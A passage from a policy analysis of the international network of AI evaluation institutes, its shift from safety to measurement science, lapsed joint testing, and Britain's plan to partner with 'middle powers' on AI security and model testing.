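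President Trump has gone further and rejected global regulation. In September 2026, during a trip to New York for the UN General Assembly, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told business leaders that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. The Network cannot regulate anyone, so his remark did not apply to it directly, but it gives American officials a reason to avoid any joint project that could look like a first step towards global rules.

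### Does a focus on measurement protect cooperation?

In December 2025, the UK government attributed the Network's new name to its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The announcement is mostly about trust, adoption and economic growth. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interpreted the change as a shift from institutional safety frameworks, which it considered a narrower concern, to rigorous and comparable evaluation.

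On a favourable reading, the focus on measurement has protected the Network by giving governments with incompatible policies something they can do together. The Trump administration and the European Commission disagree about whether to regulate AI, but both need to know whether a benchmark score is reliable. Since the change of name, the members have agreed on eight principles and published detailed guidance that builds on an American draft, and all ten are still members. If the Network had insisted on talking about safety, the US might have left and taken its experience of testing frontier models with it. This is speculative, but an administration that renamed its own safety institute probably would not have welcomed the old agenda.

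On the less favourable reading, the Network has survived by giving up the work that made it worth having. Its guidance leaves out several kinds of safety test and two of the three founding priorities, synthetic content and risk assessment. To explain how an evaluator's objectives affect a test, the guidance uses the example of software that screens job applicants. According to the AI Security Institute, when the San Diego meeting discussed whether tests need a theory of harm, attendees pointed out that some evaluations, such as public benchmarks, do not measure risk.

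The record of joint testing supports this reading more strongly than the wording of the guidance does. The Network published three joint exercises in the eight months to July 2025, and Adan and colleagues found no others up to October 2026. The Network now calls itself a network for measurement, but its members have apparently not measured anything together for more than a year. The new name did not cause the break, which began several months before the change. Some of the more sensitive cooperation has moved to pairs of members, such as Britain and Canada.

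Both readings are partly right. The narrower focus has probably helped the members to keep talking and writing, but joint testing has not continued. The guidance may also be a foundation for harder work, since evaluators who cannot agree on how to run a simple benchmark are unlikely to agree about sabotage or deception. According to the AI Security Institute, members will next work on best practices for evaluating agents. The favourable reading will become much more convincing if they test those practices together on a capable agent, with the US taking part, rather than only publishing another document for private evaluators.

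### Britain's middle-power plan

Britain has also looked for partners that depend less on decisions in Washington. In April 2026, its technology secretary set out a plan to work more closely with "middle powers", countries with a significant AI sector that cannot match the US or China. Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, pointed out that five companies controlled about 70% of the world's AI computing power. She argued that Britain would gain more influence by making itself indispensable to its partners than by trying to build everything itself.

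Under the plan, Britain and its partners would invest together in areas of AI where they had an advantage and combine their work on resilience, including AI security. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) names France, Germany and Canada as possible partners. Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the British institute after it tested Anthropic's Mythos model. She also insisted that the plan would not weaken Britain's relationship with the US.

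Her most specific promise on testing was that the Network would publish best practice in July, which it did. Britain also signed its memorandum with Australia in May and renewed its partnership with Canada in October. The Cabinet Office says that Britain and Canada will work on standards that are compatible enough for each country to recognise the other's security practices. These results are mainly documents and promises of further work, and neither the Australian nor the Canadian agreement has yet led to a published joint test.

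The middle powers have not always acted together. In September, 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led the effort, and Australia, Canada and Singapore signed. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) noted that Britain did not. This appears to be the call that Canada's prime minister signed on 21 September, the day before Burnham met Trump in New York. Britain may have stayed out to avoid a quarrel, although it has not said so. A country that wants both to lead the middle powers and to keep early access to American models will again have to choose whether to sign such statements.

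Burnham presents Britain as one of the "honest brokers" of AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the role suits the British institute because it does not belong to either AI superpower and has strong technical staff. But the institute needs US permission to do its work, so it is not fully independent of the US. The dispute over access in September showed how much it depends on the US.

A group of middle powers would have plenty of evaluators but very few frontier models to test. ECFR's *Capability club* counts 73 cutting-edge models from the US and China in 2024, and 13 from the rest of the world. It recommends that middle powers share the cost of developing their own models, because the US or China could use their dependence to pressure them. Developing these models would take years and a great deal of money, and the institutes need models to test now.

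Britain, Canada, France and Japan could start with open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release and which trail the closed frontier by only a few months on cyber tasks. They could test each important release together without asking the US government or any developer. The results would come too late to influence the launch of the closed models, but they would show which dangerous skills had just become available to everybody.

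Testing closed models before release requires some leverage over their developers, and the EU has more than any other middle power. An American company that wants to sell in Europe cannot simply ignore the AI Office. But if Britain relied on the EU's leverage, developers would have more reason to fear that what they told the British institute would reach a regulator. European law also could not overcome an American export ban.

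Britain will have another opportunity in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) suggests using the presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of powerful AI, but says that Britain needs both countries' support. Middle powers can prepare proposals and test methods among themselves, but they cannot set limits on models that American and Chinese companies build at home.
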